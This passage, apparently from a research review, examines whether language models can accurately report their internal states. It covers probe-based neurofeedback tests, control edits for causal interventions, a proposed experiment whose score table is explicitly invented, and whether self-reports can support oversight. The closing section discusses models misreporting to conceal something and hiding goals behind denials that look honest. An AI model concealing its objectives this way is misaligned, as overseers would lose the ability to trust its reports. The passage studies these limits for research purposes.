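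*In-Context Neurofeedback* tested whether models can use information about their states to control them. The researchers told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score, without explaining that a probe calculated the score from its activations. Because the sentence never changed, the model couldn't raise its score by writing something more cheerful, and a reader of the conversation couldn't work out what the score measured. Four models had 50 turns for each sentence. In the sentiment test at the middle layer, the probe's reading became more positive whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Without the random scores, this rise could have been mistaken for self-control. Some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

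### Controls for a causal test

An intervention can change a report for reasons unrelated to the state it targets. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied this by adding a sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" to exam-style questions, where X was always wrong. The sentence raised the share of answers naming X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked why they had chosen X, the models rarely mentioned the expert. The computation behind the explanation could have used the expert's opinion without naming it, so the omission doesn't show whether it did.

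Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named. In the model with the largest effect, the fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the variation in held-out activation differences. Editing activations along them changed the probabilities of the explanation's next word more than editing along random directions of a similar kind. This does not by itself show that the explanation depends on the expert's opinion, because when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels recording which option the expert had named, new directions fitted by the same procedure reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

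The relevant quantity is therefore the excess over a control edit:

$$\text{specific effect} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far an edit moves the output, $I_C$ is the edit aimed at the state, and $I_0$ is a control edit the same procedure produces after the researcher removes the state's identity. Eftekharizadeh required the control to reproduce reliably less than half the effect. A fourth model met the standard on one measure, but its two edits differed in size, which could explain the result. The models that failed might still use the opinion by another route, so Eftekharizadeh's verdict on them is "not established".

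The same control would strengthen the evidence from Guo and colleagues, whose patches had strongly correlated effects on answers and explanations. They could add patches from prompts with the same answer and dependence on the hint. If those patches also changed the answer and explanation together, part of the correlation would come from patching disturbing the model in general.

Causal tests should also rule out causal bypassing, where an intervention changes the report without acting through the internal state being reported. *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) argues that these tests should also check that the report doesn't depend on the example answers in the prompt.

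### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of the studies described so far includes every comparison needed to distinguish self-access from similarity between models and from inference based on the text. A single experiment could include them all, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target and three models trained to explain it: a copy of the target, its near-twin Llama-3-8B, and Qwen3-8B. The researchers would first train a translation layer that converts the target's activations into Qwen's format. They would then check that simple probes recover as much information from the translated vectors as from the originals, because Qwen could otherwise fail just because the translation lost information.

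The main task would be to predict how activation patching changes the target's answer. Each explainer would receive the prompt, the target's original answer, the replacement vector and its location, and predict the new answer. Giving the explainers the original answer removes one advantage of sharing the target's knowledge. The researchers would also balance changed and unchanged answers within each combination of layers and token type, so that no explainer could predict well from the location alone.

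Each explainer would be trained twice from the same starting point, once with the vectors and once without. Removing the vectors only at test time would be unfair, because an explainer that had always received a vector might fail only because the input was unfamiliar. A much stronger model, trained on the same examples, would answer from the text alone. To meet Li's standard, this model could also run the target on edited prompts, using up to as much compute as the explainers.

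The explainers would get one score for matching the recorded outcome. For a second score, they would write a free-form explanation, and a separate predictor would forecast the result of a new intervention with and without reading it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) offers a template for this second test. It used 50 questions, each with seven altered versions, and both people and language models as predictors. The researchers told the human participants to predict the model's answer, not give their own. The language-model predictors included a weaker and a stronger model, which matters because Karvonen and colleagues found that trained explanations could help weak predictors and mislead strong ones.

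A second score can check the first only if it comes from separate predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models whose explanations helped predictors most also tended to have the largest advantage over borrowed explanations (rank correlation 0.66). But the researchers calculated that advantage from the same scores they used to measure how much the explanations helped, so the two would tend to rise together anyway.

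Finally, the explainers would be tested on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. They might train on feature descriptions and patching results, then answer questions about which phrase in a prompt mattered or whether the target used an unstated step. Li considers this kind of transfer critical because training answers are often impractical to collect.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They are percentages of correct patching predictions under three possible outcomes.

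| Explainer (invented scores) | Self-access | Similarity only | Text inference only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy, with vector | 78 | 72 | 61 |
| Copy, without vector | 58 | 58 | 60 |
| Near-twin, with vector | 66 | 71 | 60 |
| Near-twin, without vector | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| Qwen with translation, with vector | 65 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen with translation, without vector | 56 | 56 | 59 |
| Strong text-only reader | 58 | 58 | 63 |

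If the explainers only infer answers from the text, the vector adds almost nothing and the strong reader wins. If similarity is what matters, the vector helps the copy and the near-twin equally, and Qwen's score should rise as its translation improves. If the copy has self-access, it gains much more from the vector than the near-twin does. The difference between their gains is

$$D = (s_{\text{copy}}^{v} - s_{\text{copy}}^{0}) - (s_{\text{twin}}^{v} - s_{\text{twin}}^{0})$$

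where $s^v$ is a score with the vector and $s^0$ a score without it. $D$ is 11 points for self-access, 0 for similarity and 1 for text inference. With 2,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of about one point and $D$ of about two, if the errors are independent. The experiment could therefore detect a $D$ of 11 but not one of 2 or 3. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, since scores vary between runs.

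Even a $D$ of 11 might come from similarity, because no model resembles the target more than its copy does. Adding other models that closely resemble the target, such as versions of it fine-tuned for different lengths of time, would help test this. If the benefit of the vector shrinks steadily as the models become less similar to the target, and the copy fits the same trend, similarity is enough to explain the result. If the copy does far better than the trend predicts, self-access becomes more plausible.

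A positive result still wouldn't reveal whether the copy had made its predictions by self-simulation.

### Same answers, different routes

A different test would show whether an explainer reads the target's computation or only predicts its behaviour. It needs two versions of a model that reach the same answers through different computations. If the explainer reads the computation, it should describe the two versions differently when asked how they reach their answers.

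Suppose researchers invent a thousand books, each with an author and the author's birthplace, and train two versions of a model on them. Both versions learn who wrote each book and, separately, where each author was born. For a random half of the books, version B also learns a direct statement that the book's author was born in, say, Lyon. Version A learns the direct statements for the other half. Both versions should then answer "Lyon" when asked where the author of a given book was born, but one may have to identify the author first while the other recalls the city directly.

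Training may not produce these routes, so the researchers would have to check for them. They could replace the activation that represents the author with one for an author born in Oslo. If the answer changes to "Oslo", the model was using the author's identity. They would keep only the books for which both versions answer correctly but respond differently to this replacement.

The explainer, a copy of A or B, then has to say whether its answer depended on identifying the author. The right answer for A is always the opposite of the right answer for B. A predictor that sees only the text must treat both versions alike. If it answers "yes" with probability $p$, its expected accuracy over the pair is

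$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p + (1-p)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. Predicting behaviour perfectly doesn't help either, because both versions answer "Lyon". Mixing both routes within each version also prevents an explainer from succeeding by recognising which version it is.

The explainer could still take a shortcut by detecting that it has seen the direct statement before and inferring that it recalled the city. The test should therefore include books for which the model saw the direct statement but patching shows that it still used the author. These cases separate a state from its usual cue, which is Singh and colleagues' third property.

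Atkinson and colleagues built 32 matched pairs of models that come close to what this test requires. In each pair, both models' choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.9 or higher, but the choices of the faithful and unfaithful models depended most on different layers.

These pairs don't complete the test, because the models reported their preferences, and the correct answer was nearly the same for both models in a pair. To test whether the models can report the route, researchers could ask each one whether removing the parameters that fine-tuning added around a particular layer would change a choice, then remove them to find the correct answer. Researchers could create other pairs by restricting training to different layers, with a penalty like the one Guo and colleagues used to keep behaviour the same.

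Another result from Atkinson and colleagues shows why asking a model about its preferences isn't enough. In a single run, they let Qwen3-32B reason in writing before it reported, and its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, without the early collapse they had seen otherwise. The model may have worked out its preferences by going through sample choices, which it could do regardless of the internal computations that produced those choices.

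The correct explanation is much harder to establish for behaviour that nobody planted. Patching tests only one replacement at one place. If two routes work in parallel, blocking either one alone may leave the model's answer unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Two explanations can also be correct at different levels of detail, such as "I identified the author" and a list of the layers involved. Atkinson and colleagues point out that researchers can't validate any internal measure without a setting where they know the truth. It is an open question whether their own measure works for reports about anything more complex than simple preferences.

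*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking self-reports against interventions and other interpretability methods, testing whether they stay consistent across rewordings and repeated samples, and comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy. These checks are practical without planted routes, but they can miss errors that the methods share, and a report can stay the same across rewordings and still be wrong.

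### Is an accurate report enough for oversight?

A hospital that uses a model for diagnosis needs to know which diagnoses depended on a user's suggestion, but it may not need to know whether the model introspects. Staff could pick 500 of the model's reports at random, each saying whether a suggestion changed the diagnosis, and rerun those cases without the suggestion. If 25 reports are wrong, the error rate is about 5%, give or take two percentage points. That estimate is equally good whether the reports come from introspection, stored self-knowledge or a pattern in the questions.

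This lower standard is reasonable when the sample resembles the cases that matter and the reports save work. They save little if rerunning the model once would settle the question, and more if a test needs dozens of runs or nobody knows which part of the prompt to change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes self-reports as suitable for suggesting hypotheses and for deciding which cases to investigate first. The observer trained to predict Qwen's behaviour could be used to decide which cases to investigate first even if its high scores came entirely from learned patterns.

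Song and colleagues object that if a third party could produce the same report by the same method, asking the model is no different in practice from using an external evaluator. The report can still be useful, but there is no special reason to get it from the model itself. If an outside reader is equally accurate and costs no more, it may be the better choice, since the model could misreport to conceal something.

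The estimated error rate also applies only to the model the hospital tested. An update could change how the model responds to suggestions while its reports still follow the old pattern. Reports that depend on the current computation would be more likely to change with it, as they did in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Staff would still need to check a new sample after an update.

The lower standard fails when no outside check exists. Atkinson and colleagues give three such situations: the outputs are too long or complicated for people to understand, the behaviour is too rare to observe reliably, or the report concerns purely internal reasoning. In these cases, nobody can measure the error rate directly, and accuracy on easier questions is a poor substitute. A model that correctly describes the effects of hints might still wrongly deny having a hidden goal, and a model trained to conceal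 such a goal would give the same denial as an honest model that has none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore warns against using self-reports to establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

In these cases, people need evidence about how the model produced the report. Atkinson and colleagues' similarity measure could in principle provide some, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the report or even the language it is in. But so far the measure is too imprecise to confirm an individual model's denial.
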